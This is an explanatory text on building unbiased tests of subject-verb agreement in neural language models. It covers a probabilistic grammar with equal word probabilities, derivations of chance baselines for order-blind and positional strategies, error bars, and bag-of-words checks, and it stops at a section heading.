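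Reordering a sentence makes it strange when its nouns can't plausibly swap roles. Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) avoided this in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* by choosing the vocabulary first. Their sentence generator used only nouns for people, such as *professor*, *lawyer* and *student*, and only verbs that plausibly fit any of them, such as *help*, *follow* and *meet*. It produced thousands of sentences from fourteen nouns and verbs.

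The test sentences also vary in structure. For example, the event of a professor helping a student can appear as an active sentence (*the professor helped the student*), as a passive one (*the student was helped by the professor*) or inside a relative clause (*the student that the professor helped was sleeping*), so a model can't tell who helped whom from the words or their order alone. The generator records the event behind each sentence, which provides the correct answer automatically.

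The researchers used these sentences to test models that compress a sentence into a single vector. A classifier received the vector, a noun and a verb, and had to say whether the noun referred to the one performing the action. It was trained on 4,000 examples and tested on 1,000 new ones with new combinations of noun and verb. Accuracy for the four models that process words in sequence ranged from 50.1% (InferSent) to 63.7%. As a check, the researchers also tested a model that only averages word vectors. It scored 51.3%, which indicates that the words alone carried almost no information about the answer.

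On a second task, saying whether the noun came before the verb, the same four models scored between 86.4% and 93.2%. Their vectors contained information about word order, but the simple classifier could not get much from them about who did what. A more powerful classifier might have extracted more. The comparison is still a reason to be wary of tests with only one sentence pattern, because if the subject always comes first, a model can pass by tracking order alone.

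The choice of vocabulary makes the sentences plausible, but even among people, some roles are more likely than others. Professors, for example, probably help students more often than students help professors. The generator balances the roles instead of following such tendencies, so they should mislead a model about as often as they help it.

### Equal probabilities for all words

Balancing the roles removes the need to restrict the vocabulary. Lepori and colleagues wrote a PCFG in which every noun is equally likely to appear in any noun position, so a fern can hate a singer. An object is also as likely to be plural after a singular subject as after a plural one, so the object's number is no longer a cue. On 400 sentences from this grammar, three of their networks scored at least 96%, while the order-blind network fell to about chance.

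The two balanced designs differ in how strongly word co-occurrence favours the wrong noun. In a sentence about a professor and a lawyer, it hardly favours either noun, so a model with a weak grasp of syntax may still get the answer right. In *The fern hates the singers*, it strongly favours the wrong noun. A model that relies on co-occurrence will choose confidently and be wrong as often as it is right, and its errors should be concentrated in sentences with an inanimate subject and a living object of different number. A tester can look for that pattern, which an average score doesn't show.

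The grammar leaves a positional cue in place. All its sentences have the order subject, verb, object, and any prepositional phrase follows the noun it modifies, so the subject is always the first noun. A model that matches the verb to the first noun gets every sentence right. Marvin and Linzen's templates include sentences on which this strategy fails, such as *The bankers knew the officer smiles*.

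### Whether strange sentences make the test unfair

Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that the words in a nonce sentence would rarely occur together in real text. The same is true of many sentences from Lepori and colleagues' grammar. A network might fail on such sentences because they are so unlike its training data, not because it hasn't learned syntax.

Strangeness is less of a problem for minimal pairs, because both sentences are equally strange. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that if two sentences express the same message, comparing their probabilities can show which one is grammatical, however unlikely the message is. *The fern hates the singers* and *The fern hate the singers* are equally absurd, so the absurdity should lower both probabilities without favouring either. But it could still disrupt how a network finds the subject, and the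 comparison would not correct for that.

In recent language models, any such disruption seems to be small. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports an experiment with SCaMP, a set of minimal pairs with plausible and implausible versions. The implausible sentences all break selectional restrictions, as many sentences from Lepori and colleagues' grammar do. The researchers trained probes to recognise grammatical sentences using only plausible examples, then tested them on both versions. The probes scored an average of 1.06 percentage points lower on the implausible sentences, with results for individual models ranging from a gain of 0.57 points to a loss of 4.34. But these probes judged whole sentences, not just agreement, and the smaller networks of 2018 and 2020 may have been more easily disturbed.

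The opposite confusion can also occur. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a probe trained to separate ordinary sentences from versions damaged by random changes, such as inserting or deleting words. The paper acknowledges that some of these changes may make a sentence implausible instead of ungrammatical. Agreement pairs carry little of this risk because the two sentences differ only in the form of the verb.

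### Matching the design to the question

| Design | Cue removed | Cue left | Naturalness | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sentences with attractors | Recency | Animacy, noun-verb co-occurrence | High | Low |
| Nonce substitution | Animacy and co-occurrence, on average | Function words, positions typical of the source text | Real structures, no sensible meaning | Medium |
| Templates with plausible words | Recency; word cues where the nouns are interchangeable | Fit between verb and subject in some templates | Fairly high, but repetitive | High |
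| Same words, different order | Anything that depends only on which words occur | Position | Often one natural and one odd sentence per pair | High for words, lower for structure if the source is real text |
| Nouns that suit every role | Animacy and most co-occurrence; position if the structure varies | Slight preferences between roles, unless balanced | High, with a small vocabulary | High |
| PCFG with equal word probabilities | Animacy, co-occurrence, link between subject and object number | Position, if the subject always comes first | Low | Very high |

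Natural sentences are best for estimating how often a model will make mistakes in ordinary text. Nonce substitution is better for comparing performance on the same structures with and without helpful words, provided that native speakers also take the test. Templates are best for finding the constructions that cause trouble, because the tester can produce as many examples of a rare construction as of a common one.

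Reordered sentences give the most direct evidence that a model uses word order at all. A vocabulary of interchangeable nouns is better when a model's failure could plausibly be blamed on the strangeness of the test sentences, or when people will take the same test.

A PCFG is the strongest option when the tester needs an exact baseline score, because the probability of every combination of words can be calculated from the rules. It can also generate any number of training sentences, each with its correct parse. Lepori and colleagues needed these parses for their tree-based networks. For natural sentences, they had to rely on automatic parsers, which tend to make more mistakes on the complicated sentences that an agreement test needs.

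## Writing a grammar that makes every noun equally likely as subject and object

Lepori and colleagues generated their test set from a vocabulary of 17 nouns, 17 verbs, 13 adjectives, four prepositions and the word *the*. Their grammar has to make the verb agree with its subject in number while keeping all other word choices independent of the rest of the sentence.

### The rules

Because a PCFG makes each choice independently, a grammar with one symbol for all nouns and one for all verbs would produce *the fern hate the singer* as readily as *the fern hates the singer*. Separate singular and plural symbols, marked *sg* and *pl*, prevent this. DetP stands for a full noun phrase such as *the sad teachers*, NP for the part after *the*, PP for a prepositional phrase and VP for the verb with its object.

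| Symbol | Possible replacements | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| S | DetP_sg VP_sg, DetP_pl VP_pl | 1/2 each |
| DetP_sg | Det NP_sg | 1 |
| NP_sg | Adj NP_sg | 0.1 |
| NP_sg | NP_sg PP | 0.1 |
| NP_sg | Noun_sg | 0.8 |
| PP | Prep DetP_sg, Prep DetP_pl | 1/2 each |
| VP_sg | Verb_sg DetP_sg, Verb_sg DetP_pl | 1/2 each |
| Det | the | 1 |
| Noun_sg | people: actor, dancer, doctor, nurse, president, singer, student, teacher; animals: bear, bird, squirrel; plants and things: car, chair, cloud, fern, plane, plant | 1/17 each |
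| Verb_sg | arrests, bites, brings, buys, carries, creates, destroys, eats, fights, hates, kicks, leaves, likes, loves, pleases, shoots, takes | 1/17 each |
| Adj | fancy, green, handsome, pretty, large, big, scary, nice, happy, sad, dangerous, evil, sloppy | 1/13 each |
| Prep | on, by, near, around | 1/4 each |

The plural symbols have matching rules, except that the printed rule for VP_pl contains what is almost certainly a misprint, discussed below.

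The subject and verb always agree because the first rule chooses their number together. Adding an adjective or a prepositional phrase to a singular NP leaves it singular. The noun inside the prepositional phrase is independently singular or plural with equal probability, so attractors can occur but can't change the verb's number.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen used the same technique in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (2018), writing separate rules for sentences with singular and plural subjects. The relative clauses in their grammar have their own verbs, so they also needed separate singular and plural rules.

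The NP rules are the only ones with unequal probabilities, because an NP can expand into a phrase that contains another NP, or two if it gains a prepositional phrase, and the process might never end. Manning and Schütze (1999), in *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing*, give an example in which S becomes *rhubarb* with probability 1/3 and two new S symbols with probability 2/3. Half of the total probability then goes to infinite trees that never produce a sentence.

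A builder can check for this problem by counting the new NPs that each replacement produces on average. If an NP gains an adjective with probability *a* and a prepositional phrase with probability *b*, this number is *a* + 2*b*, and the average sentence length is finite only if it is below 1. In Lepori and colleagues' grammar it is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the three options had been equally likely, it would have been 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. Every sentence would still have ended eventually, but the average length would have been infinite, and a large sample would probably have included some very long sentences.

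### Deriving a sentence

Lepori and colleagues give the example *The fern near the sad teachers hates the singer*. The table shows how the grammar produces this sentence by replacing the leftmost symbol each time, with some steps combined.

| Rules applied | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S → DetP_sg VP_sg | 1/2 | DetP_sg VP_sg |
| DetP_sg → Det NP_sg, Det → the | 1 | the NP_sg VP_sg |
| NP_sg → NP_sg PP | 0.1 | the NP_sg PP VP_sg |
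| NP_sg → Noun_sg, Noun_sg → fern | 0.8 × 1/17 | the fern PP VP_sg |
| PP → Prep DetP_pl | 1/2 | the fern Prep DetP_pl VP_sg |
| Prep → near | 1/4 | the fern near DetP_pl VP_sg |
| DetP_pl → Det NP_pl, Det → the | 1 | the fern near the NP_pl VP_sg |
| NP_pl → Adj NP_pl, Adj → sad | 0.1 × 1/13 | the fern near the sad NP_pl VP_sg |
| NP_pl → Noun_pl, Noun_pl → teachers | 0.8 × 1/17 | the fern near the sad teachers VP_sg |
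| VP_sg → Verb_sg DetP_sg | 1/2 | the fern near the sad teachers Verb_sg DetP_sg |
| Verb_sg → hates | 1/17 | the fern near the sad teachers hates DetP_sg |
| DetP_sg → Det NP_sg, Det → the | 1 | the fern near the sad teachers hates the NP_sg |
| NP_sg → Noun_sg, Noun_sg → singer | 0.8 × 1/17 | the fern near the sad teachers hates the singer |

The sentence has only one parse, so its probability is the product of these numbers:

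(1/2)³ × 0.1² × 0.8³ × (1/17)⁴ × 1/4 × 1/13 ≈ 1.47 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one in 6.8 billion. It is so small because the sentence takes many choices to produce, and the absurdity of a fern that hates someone has no effect on it. The shorter *The fern hates the singer* has a probability of about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵.

When a sentence has more than one parse, its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its parses. For example, the grammar can build *the sad fern near the cloud* by adding either the adjective or the prepositional phrase first, so a sentence containing this phrase is twice as probable as either parse alone.

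Exchanging *fern* and *singer* gives *The singer near the sad teachers hates the fern*. The derivation uses the same rules, except that *singer* is now chosen as the subject and *fern* as the object. Each choice has a probability of 1/17, so the product of the rule probabilities stays the same.

This exchange doesn't change the verb, because both nouns are singular. The agreement test depends on exchanges that do change it, such as turning *The fern hates the singers* into *The singers hate the fern*. These two sentences are also equally probable, at about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ each. Someone who knows only that a sentence contains *fern*, *singers* and some form of *hate* can therefore only guess whether the verb is singular or plural.

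### Why the words no longer reveal the subject

The general property is that, for every singular noun *n*,

P(*n* | subject, singular) = P(*n* | object, singular) = 1/17,

and the same holds for plural nouns. It follows from Bayes' rule that

P(subject | *n*, singular) = P(subject | singular).

A noun's identity therefore doesn't change the probability that it is the subject. The verb doesn't change it either, since each of the 17 verbs has a probability of 1/17 whatever the subject and object are. Lepori and colleagues didn't strictly need this second property because their task hides the verb, but it matters when someone uses the same sentences to test a language model that chooses between *hates* and *hate*.

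Manning and Schütze list the three conditions behind these equations. The probability of replacing a symbol in a certain way must not depend on where its words appear in the sentence, on the words outside it, or on the symbols above it in the tree. A subject noun phrase is directly under S, and an object noun phrase is directly under VP, so the last condition gives a noun the same probability in both roles. The second condition keeps the verb independent of the nouns.

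Real English doesn't meet the last condition. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, report that in a collection of conversations, 91% of subjects were pronouns but only 34% of objects were. Models of English usually account for this by splitting the noun-phrase symbol according to where it occurs, but a test builder has to avoid this split.

A grammar can satisfy all three conditions and still reveal the subject if it uses different symbols for subjects and objects. The grammar in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) needs separate symbols to put *he* in subject position and *them* in object position. Its ordinary nouns come from a shared list, so they don't reveal their role, but pronouns like *he* and *them* do.

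The same problem can be harder to spot. One grammar printed in *Open Sesame* (Lin, Tan and Frank, 2019) allows adjectives on objects but not on the main subject. A model trained on those sentences could learn that a noun with an adjective is never the subject. Lepori and colleagues avoid this by using the same rules to generate subjects, objects and nouns in prepositional phrases.

The property can hold even when some nouns are more common than others, as in the small language of dogs and ferns. Giving every noun the same probability has the practical advantage that each one gets tested about equally often.

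The equations describe the grammar, so a sample of 400 sentences will match them only approximately. Each singular or plural noun form should be the main noun of the subject about 12 times, but by chance a form could easily appear 16 times as subject and eight times as object. To remove such imbalances, a builder can add a copy of every sentence with the subject and object swapped, adjusting the verb where necessary.

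### What the grammar leaves unchanged

A network trained on Wikipedia may still treat *singer* as a likelier subject than *fern*, because balancing the nouns across subject and object in the test sentences doesn't change what the network learned from real text.

Many of the generated sentences would contradict such a preference. Eleven of the 17 nouns refer to people or animals and six to plants or things, so an inanimate subject with a human or animal object has a probability of 6/17 × 11/17, or 22.8%, the same as the reverse. In the English clauses that Mahowald and colleagues used, a human or animal subject with an inanimate object was nine times as common as the reverse. The two nouns in the generated sentences differ in number half of the time, so animacy should suggest the wrong answer in about 46 of 400 sentences and the right answer in another 46.

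One way to avoid learned preferences is to invent the words. *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* (2021) uses made-up nouns, verbs and adjectives in a grammar with number agreement. This suits networks trained from scratch on the artificial language, but a model trained on English wouldn't have learned which invented nouns are plural. The grammar also marks subjects and objects with special particles, which a tester would have to remove to find out whether a model uses word order.

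The subject is also still the first noun in every sentence, so high accuracy can hide a reliance on word order. Lin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find the subject from BERT's word vectors, using 40,000 generated sentences in which the subject was always the first noun, such as *the bee can sting*. On new sentences of the same kind, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer for both versions of BERT they tested.

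They then tested the classifiers on sentences like *the queen bee can sting*, where the subject noun *bee* follows another noun. Accuracy remained nearly perfect in the later layers of the smaller BERT but fell below chance for the larger one. Both did poorly on *the queen's bee can sting*. Lin and colleagues couldn't explain the larger model's failure, but they suspected that the possessives were difficult because *'s* can also be short for *is*.

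Hobbs and McCoy use a sentence pattern that rules out both simple positional strategies. In *By the protectors the trader by the teachers trades*, the subject *trader* is neither the first noun nor the one nearest the verb. Lepori and colleagues' grammar could produce similar sentences with two more rules, S → PP DetP_sg VP_sg and its plural equivalent.

In longer sentences, the number of singular and plural nouns also helps predict whether the subject is singular or plural. If a sentence has two singular nouns and one plural noun, the subject is singular two times out of three, because each noun is equally likely to be the subject. A model could use this pattern without using word order or meaning.

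Most of the sentences are odd. Clouds can arrest plants, students can eat planes, and any noun can be handsome or sloppy. Restricting each verb to plausible subjects would bring back the co-occurrence cue that the grammar is designed to remove.

### Choosing the vocabulary

A small vocabulary is easy to check by hand, but each word has a large effect on the result. With 17 nouns, one noun that a network handles badly accounts for about 6% of the subjects. McCoy, Frank and Linzen used 26 nouns, and Hobbs and McCoy used 40 nouns and 40 verbs, each in singular and plural form.

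A larger vocabulary is more likely to include words that a model doesn't know. *Evaluating German Transformer Language Models with Syntactic Agreement Tests* (2020) uses 13,002 sentences generated from only 88 words, which have 171 forms in total. The researchers chose common words to avoid any that their models didn't know.

Typing errors can also change the probabilities. The noun list in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* has 16 entries with equal probabilities, but *cat* appears twice, so it is twice as likely as any other noun. This doesn't help a model tell the subject from the object, because both are drawn from the same list. A short program that looks for repeated entries and checks that the probabilities for each symbol sum to 1 would catch most mistakes of this kind.

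Words that can be either nouns or verbs cause a subtler problem. Lepori and colleagues' nouns include *plant*, *bear*, *nurse* and *chair*, all of which can be verbs, but in their sentences *the* or an adjective always comes first, which makes the noun reading clear. Their verbs would be riskier in a test where a language model has to choose the verb form. After *The fern*, a model may give *leaves* a high probability because *fern leaves* is a common phrase, and the test would then count a predicted plural noun as a correct singular verb. *The plant shoots* has the same problem. A grammar builder can delete such forms, much as Gulordava and colleagues excluded them from their nonce sentences.

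Every noun also needs different singular and plural forms, so *fish*, which Lin and colleagues' grammar lists as both, would be unusable here.

### Balancing singular and plural

Because the first rule chooses singular or plural with equal probability, a model that always gives the same answer should score about 50%. A random sample of 400 sentences will usually contain between 180 and 220 singular ones, so the score could be anywhere from 45% to 55%. Generating 200 singular and 200 plural sentences makes it exactly 50%.

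Pairing the items gives more control. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) pairs *The farmer near the clerks knows many people* with *The farmers near the clerk know many people*. Like Yao and colleagues, the researchers give credit only if the model gets both right, which lowers the score for random guessing to 25%.

The object's number needs the same care, and here the printed grammar has a fault. A singular verb can take a singular or a plural object, but the rule for plural verbs lists the same option twice:

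VP_pl → Verb_pl DetP_pl, or Verb_pl DetP_pl.

Taken literally, this means that a plural verb never has a singular object, so *The singers hate the fern* would be impossible. Subject and object would both be plural in half of the sentences, both singular in a quarter, and different in a quarter. A model that always gave the verb the same number as the object would be right 75% of the time.

This is probably a misprint for one plural and one singular object. Lepori and colleagues state in a note that in sentences with only two nouns, the nouns agree in number half the time. The corrected rule gives that figure, whereas the printed rule would give three quarters. The same line appears in the conference proceedings version, so anyone who copies the grammar from either version needs to correct it. The researchers also put their code and data online, where readers can check the actual sentences.

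### Setting the rate of prepositional phrases

Prepositional phrases after the subject are the only source of attractors in this grammar, so their frequency determines how well it tests for the recency heuristic. If an NP becomes a bare noun with probability *c* and gains a prepositional phrase with probability *b*, the chance that it ends up with at least one is *b*/(*b* + *c*). For the test set this is 0.1/0.9, or one subject in nine. The chance that a sentence has a prepositional phrase after the subject, the object or both is

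1 − (8/9)² = 17/81 ≈ 21%.

The rate of about one third in Lepori and colleagues' caption may refer to the average number of prepositional phrases per sentence, which is 0.29 for the test set and 0.35 for the 500 sentences they generated for additional training. Or the printed probabilities may differ slightly from those they used.

Only about 6% of the test sentences, or roughly 25 out of 400, should contain an attractor, so the set is much better at detecting reliance on word cues than reliance on the nearest noun. Raising *b* to 0.3 and lowering *c* to 0.6 would give one subject in three a prepositional phrase, but would also raise the average number of nouns per sentence from 2.3 to four. Using a separate grammar for each sentence pattern avoids this trade-off. The German test uses separate grammars for its 14 types of test, which contain between 64 and 2,160 sentences each.

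PCFGs favour short sentences, as Manning and Schütze point out. In Lepori and colleagues' grammar, 64% of the sentences are five words long, for example *The cloud kicks the nurse*.

### Keeping training and test sentences apart

If a model trains on sentences from the same grammar, some of them may also appear in the test set. The grammar can produce 4 × 17³ = 19,652 different five-word sentences, and about 256 of the sentences in a test set of 400 should be five words long. With that many, one or two repeats are likely within the test set itself.

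Lepori and colleagues made sure that their additional training sentences didn't overlap with the test set used after that training. By chance alone, the two sets would have shared only about 0.5 sentences on average, because the researchers had changed the noun phrase probabilities for the training sentences to 0.69 for an adjective, 0.04 for a prepositional phrase and 0.27 for a bare noun. Nouns in the training sentences therefore have about 2.6 adjectives on average, compared with one for every eight nouns in the test sentences.

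Removing duplicates can also change the mix of sentences. McCoy, Frank and Linzen generated 120,000 unique sentences from their larger grammar. Doing the same with Lepori and colleagues' grammar would reduce the share of five-word sentences from 64% to at most 16%, because that grammar can produce too few different ones.

Even if the training and test sets share no sentences, a model can learn the vocabulary and sentence patterns from the training set. Hobbs and McCoy therefore also held back some noun-verb pairs. For each verb, they excluded 10 of the 40 nouns from every training sentence containing that verb, so that they could test the model on pairs it had never seen.

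## Calculating what a model without syntax would score

The score that counts as chance depends on what a model can do without syntax. Lepori and colleagues give chance as 50% in the caption of their results chart, but in a footnote they put it at about 75% for the sentences from their grammar. A model that guesses at random on every sentence would score 50%, while one that recognises the nouns but can't tell which is the subject would score 75%. The order-blind network scored 73.8%, which looks like partial success if chance is 50% but like failure if it is 75%.

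The 50% and 75% baseline scores both come from Lepori and colleagues' paper. The other baseline scores below for their test set are calculated from the rules of their grammar.

### Strategies that ignore word order

Most of the generated sentences have two nouns, a subject and an object, and each is equally likely to be singular or plural. In half of the sentences, the two nouns have the same number, so a model gets the verb right whichever noun it follows. In the other half it has to guess. Its expected score is

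0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, or 75%.

With the verb hidden, *The fern hates the singers* and *The singers hate the fern* are identical to an order-blind model. The grammar produces them equally often, and any answer is right for one and wrong for the other. This is true of any guessing strategy, including always picking the animate noun or answering "singular" when in doubt. No order-blind strategy can average more than 75%, though a poor one can do worse.

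Longer sentences hardly change the result. The order-blind network receives a parse that attaches each prepositional phrase to the noun it modifies, so it still has only two candidates for the subject. A bag-of-words model, which receives the words as an unordered collection, gets no parse, so its best strategy is to guess the number, singular or plural, that most of the nouns have. In a sentence with three nouns, all three have the same number a quarter of the time. Otherwise the subject is in the majority two times out of three, so the model again scores 75%. With four nouns the score drops to 69%, but such sentences are rare, and the average over the whole grammar is just under 75%.

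The misprinted rule for plural verbs would have raised the baseline. If plural verbs really took only plural objects, the nouns would differ in number in just a quarter of the sentences, and guessing on those would give

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, or 87.5%.

A network trained on such sentences could even score 100% without using word order, because every mixed pair would have a singular subject and the network could answer "plural" only when both nouns are plural. The order-blind network scored close to 75%, far below 87.5%, which is good evidence that the actual test sentences followed the corrected rule.

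### Strategies that follow position

The recency heuristic fails only when the nearest noun before the verb differs in number from the subject. In this grammar, that requires a prepositional phrase after the subject, which one subject in nine has. The nearest noun then has the wrong number half of the time, and the heuristic's score is

1 − 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18, or 94.4%.

Lepori and colleagues write that about a third of the sentences contain prepositional phrases, which implies a baseline below 94.4%. If subjects and objects are equally likely to have one, the chance *q* for each satisfies 1 − (1 − *q*)² = 1/3, so *q* is about 18% and the recency heuristic would score about 91%. If they meant the average number of prepositional phrases per sentence, 94.4% is the right baseline.

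The recency heuristic fails on only about 22 of the 400 sentences, or 37 with the higher rate, so this test set hardly tests for recency. That test requires Lepori and colleagues' natural sentences with attractors.

The few sentences with a prepositional phrase after the subject are still informative because different strategies fail on different sentences. The table gives expected scores for sentences with three nouns, such as *The fern near the teachers hates the singer*. The order-blind model in the third column has a parse, and the bag-of-words model follows the majority.

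| Noun in the prepositional phrase, compared with the subject | Object, compared with the subject | Order-blind with a parse | Bag of words | Nearest noun before the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | Same number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same number | Different number | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Different number | Same number | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Different number | Different number | 50% | 0% | 0% |
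| Average | | 75% | 75% | 50% |

The two models without word order have the same average, so only the separate rows distinguish them. A tester can therefore learn much more by generating equal numbers of all four types and reporting a score for each than by using a random sample of the same size.

### How much a score can vary by chance

These baseline scores are averages over all the test sets that the grammar could produce, and a particular set of 400 sentences may give a somewhat different result. For *n* independent sentences and a true accuracy of *p*, the standard error is

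√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.75 × 0.25/400) ≈ 0.022.

About 95% of sample scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. A model with a true accuracy of 75% would usually score between 71% and 79%, which is between 283 and 317 of 400 sentences right. With 4,000 sentences, the range would narrow to 73.7–76.3%, and a grammar can generate the extra sentences with almost no additional work.

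The same calculation for the recency heuristic gives a range of 92% to 97%. The BiLSTM's 96.0% is within that range, so its score on this set doesn't show whether it relied on recency.

Lepori and colleagues averaged their results over three training runs. This reduces the effect of variation between runs, but the sentences were the same each time, so a sample that happened to be easy would have raised all three scores.

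Sentences can also resemble each other too closely to count as independent evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the number of test items and the standard error with every score, and adjusting the standard error when items come in related groups. On data from two popular tests of language models, the adjusted standard errors could be more than three times as large as the unadjusted ones. Generated sentences are related in this way if they share a template or a difficult word. When the test set has only 17 nouns, a network that misreads one will make the same mistake in many sentences, and the unadjusted standard error will make the score look more certain than it is.

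The formula is also unreliable for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that error bars from this kind of approximation can be very misleading with fewer than a few hundred items. The formula should work for four hundred sentences and a score near 75%, but the subsets of interest are much smaller. Suppose a network is right on all 22 sentences that the recency heuristic gets wrong. The formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the network could never fail on such a sentence. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, gives a more sensible range of 85% to 100%.

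### Scoring only the sentences that require a choice

Sentences whose subject and object have the same number don't help distinguish an order-blind model from one that uses syntax, because both get them right. If the tester leaves them out, the order-blind score falls from 75% to 50%, and the gap between it and a perfect score grows from 25 points to 50.

| Strategy | All sentences | All sentences, if the misprinted rule were real | Only sentences whose subject and object differ in number |
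|---|---|---|---|
| Always singular | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Same number as the object | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| Order-blind, guessing when the nouns differ | 75% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Nearest noun before the verb | 94.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| First noun | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*The last column assumes the corrected grammar.*

Removing the easy sentences makes it easier to distinguish perfect performance from guessing. In a set of 400, about 200 sentences would remain, and the standard error at 50% would be 3.5 points. Perfect performance is 14 standard errors above guessing on these 200 sentences, compared with 11.5 on the full set. The distance increases despite the smaller sample because the proportion of easy sentences in the full set also varies by chance. Generating 400 sentences that all require a choice would increase the distance to 20 standard errors.

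If a study has published only an overall score, a reader can estimate the model's accuracy on the harder sentences. If half of the sentences are easy and the model gets all of those right, an overall score of *s* means an accuracy of 2*s* − 1 on the harder half. An overall score of 80% would mean 60% on the harder half, and 90% would mean 80%. A model that scores 90% overall would therefore choose the wrong noun in one out of five of the harder sentences.

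Including a swapped copy of every sentence removes the sampling error from this baseline. A model that ignores word order and always gives the same answer to the same words then scores exactly 50% on the sentences that require a choice, however few there are.

### When an item has two parts

Scoring rules change the baseline as well. For each agreement item, *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* requires a model to prefer the right verb in both a singular and a plural version:

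P(*knows* | *The farmer near the clerks*) > P(*know* | *The farmer near the clerks*), and

P(*know* | *The farmers near the clerk*) > P(*knows* | *The farmers near the clerk*).

Random guessing passes 25% of items. The researchers say that a model that ignores the context but gives the two verb forms different probabilities would score 50%. Their own formula gives 0%, because such a model prefers the same verb form in both versions of an item, so it gets one of them wrong. The 50% would be correct if each comparison counted separately.

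A model that relies on word cues can also beat the 25% guessing rate under this rule. If it always treats *farmer* as a likelier subject than *clerk*, wherever the words appear, it passes both comparisons, and if it prefers *clerk*, it fails both. When the nouns are equally suitable as subjects, about half of its preferences will happen to be right, so it will score 50% without using word order. The recency heuristic scores 0%, because the nearest noun is an attractor in both versions.

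The same paper tests words like *any* and *ever*, which normally need a negative word such as *no* in the right place earlier in the sentence. Each item has four versions, and a model must satisfy three inequalities between their probabilities. The paper gives the chance score as 5/32, or 15.6%, assuming the probabilities are ordered randomly. But four values can be ordered in 24 ways, and five of those satisfy all three inequalities, so the chance score is 5/24, or 20.8%.

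On small test sets, a guesser's score can fall well above or below these baselines by chance, and most of the paper's sets contain 20 to 30 items. With 24 items and a 25% chance of passing each, a guesser would usually pass between two and ten, so a score of 40% on a single set would be weak evidence that a model does better than guessing.

### Simple models to run on the same test

Calculation works when the strategy is fixed and the test set's probabilities are known. For natural sentences, or for tests that involve further training, it is usually easier to run a simple model and measure its score.

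The simplest baseline always chooses the most common verb form. In the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected, 32% of subjects were plural, so always answering "singular" would score 68%. Lepori and colleagues avoided this imbalance by using equal numbers of singular and plural sentences, which also discouraged their networks from favouring one answer.

Networks trained on ordinary text develop such preferences. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) split each prediction of an LSTM language model trained by Gulordava and colleagues into the part that came from a chosen phrase, such as the subject, and the part from the rest of the sentence or the network's fixed internal values. The model's predictions of plural verbs depended strongly on the subject, but its predictions of singular verbs did not. The network seemed to default to the singular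 and to need evidence only for the plural. A model like this can do well on singular sentences without finding the subject, so a tester should report singular and plural accuracy separately even when the test set is balanced.

An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it. In Lepori and colleagues' grammar, the subject noun comes directly before the verb in eight out of nine sentences. An n-gram model that had learned only which nouns and verbs can appear next to each other could therefore match the recency heuristic's 94.4%.

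In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) tested n-gram models on two sets of minimal pairs, BLiMP and the simpler Zorro. They trained two models on speech to children, one on sequences of up to five words and the other on sequences of grammatical labels. BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on the same material, averaged 78.9% on Zorro, compared with 63.4% for the word model and 57.6% for the label model. But at least one of the n-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 tests and on about a third of BLiMP's 67.

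They also wrote a simple rule for each test that used only the position or presence of particular words. For example, choosing the sentence whose third-last word was *the* solved one Zorro test about sentence structure. These rules averaged 94.0% on Zorro and 84.4% on BLiMP. In BLiMP's agreement tests, the subject is always the first noun, so a single rule works even when other nouns come before the verb.

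The rules are a weaker kind of baseline than the n-gram models because Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote them after seeing the tests and could choose a different rule for each. A network trained on ordinary text doesn't have that advantage. The researchers don't claim that language models use these rules, but they show that most of the tests can't rule this out.

### The bag-of-words check

A bag-of-words model can score well above chance on a task that seems to require word order. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) gave a classifier a sentence vector and two words from the sentence, and asked it which word came first. When the sentence vector was an average of word vectors, which contains no information about order, the classifier was still right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With vectors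 from an LSTM, it was right 91% of the time.

To find out why, they removed the sentence vector and trained the classifier on the two words alone. Accuracy fell by only about three points, because some words tend to come before others in English and the classifier had learned these tendencies. When the researchers shuffled the words of the sentences, so that this knowledge no longer helped, accuracy with averaged vectors fell to chance. Accuracy with the LSTM's vectors fell only slightly, so those vectors did record the order of the words in the particular sentence.

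The 70% result led Ettinger and colleagues to build a bag-of-words check into their tests of sentence vectors. If averaged word vectors beat chance on a task that requires word order, the choice of words must be correlated with the answer, and the tester should revise the data. Averaged vectors scored 51.3% on a task about who performed an action, 50.9% on one about which verb was negated, and 55.0% on one about word order. With 1,000 test items, a guesser would usually score between 47% and 53%, so the first two results are consistent with guessing but the third is not. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the 55.0% to a slight bias from always asking about one noun and one verb.

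They also replaced the sentence vectors with random numbers, and then did the same for the words in the question. Accuracy was at chance both times, so neither input was enough by itself.

A bag-of-words model may score well above 50% on an agreement test even if nothing is wrong with the test set, so its score is useful as a check only when compared with a calculated baseline. On Lepori and colleagues' sentences, the model should score about 75%, and only a score clearly above that would suggest that the words alone reveal the subject.

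### Passing a test of syntax with scrambled sentences

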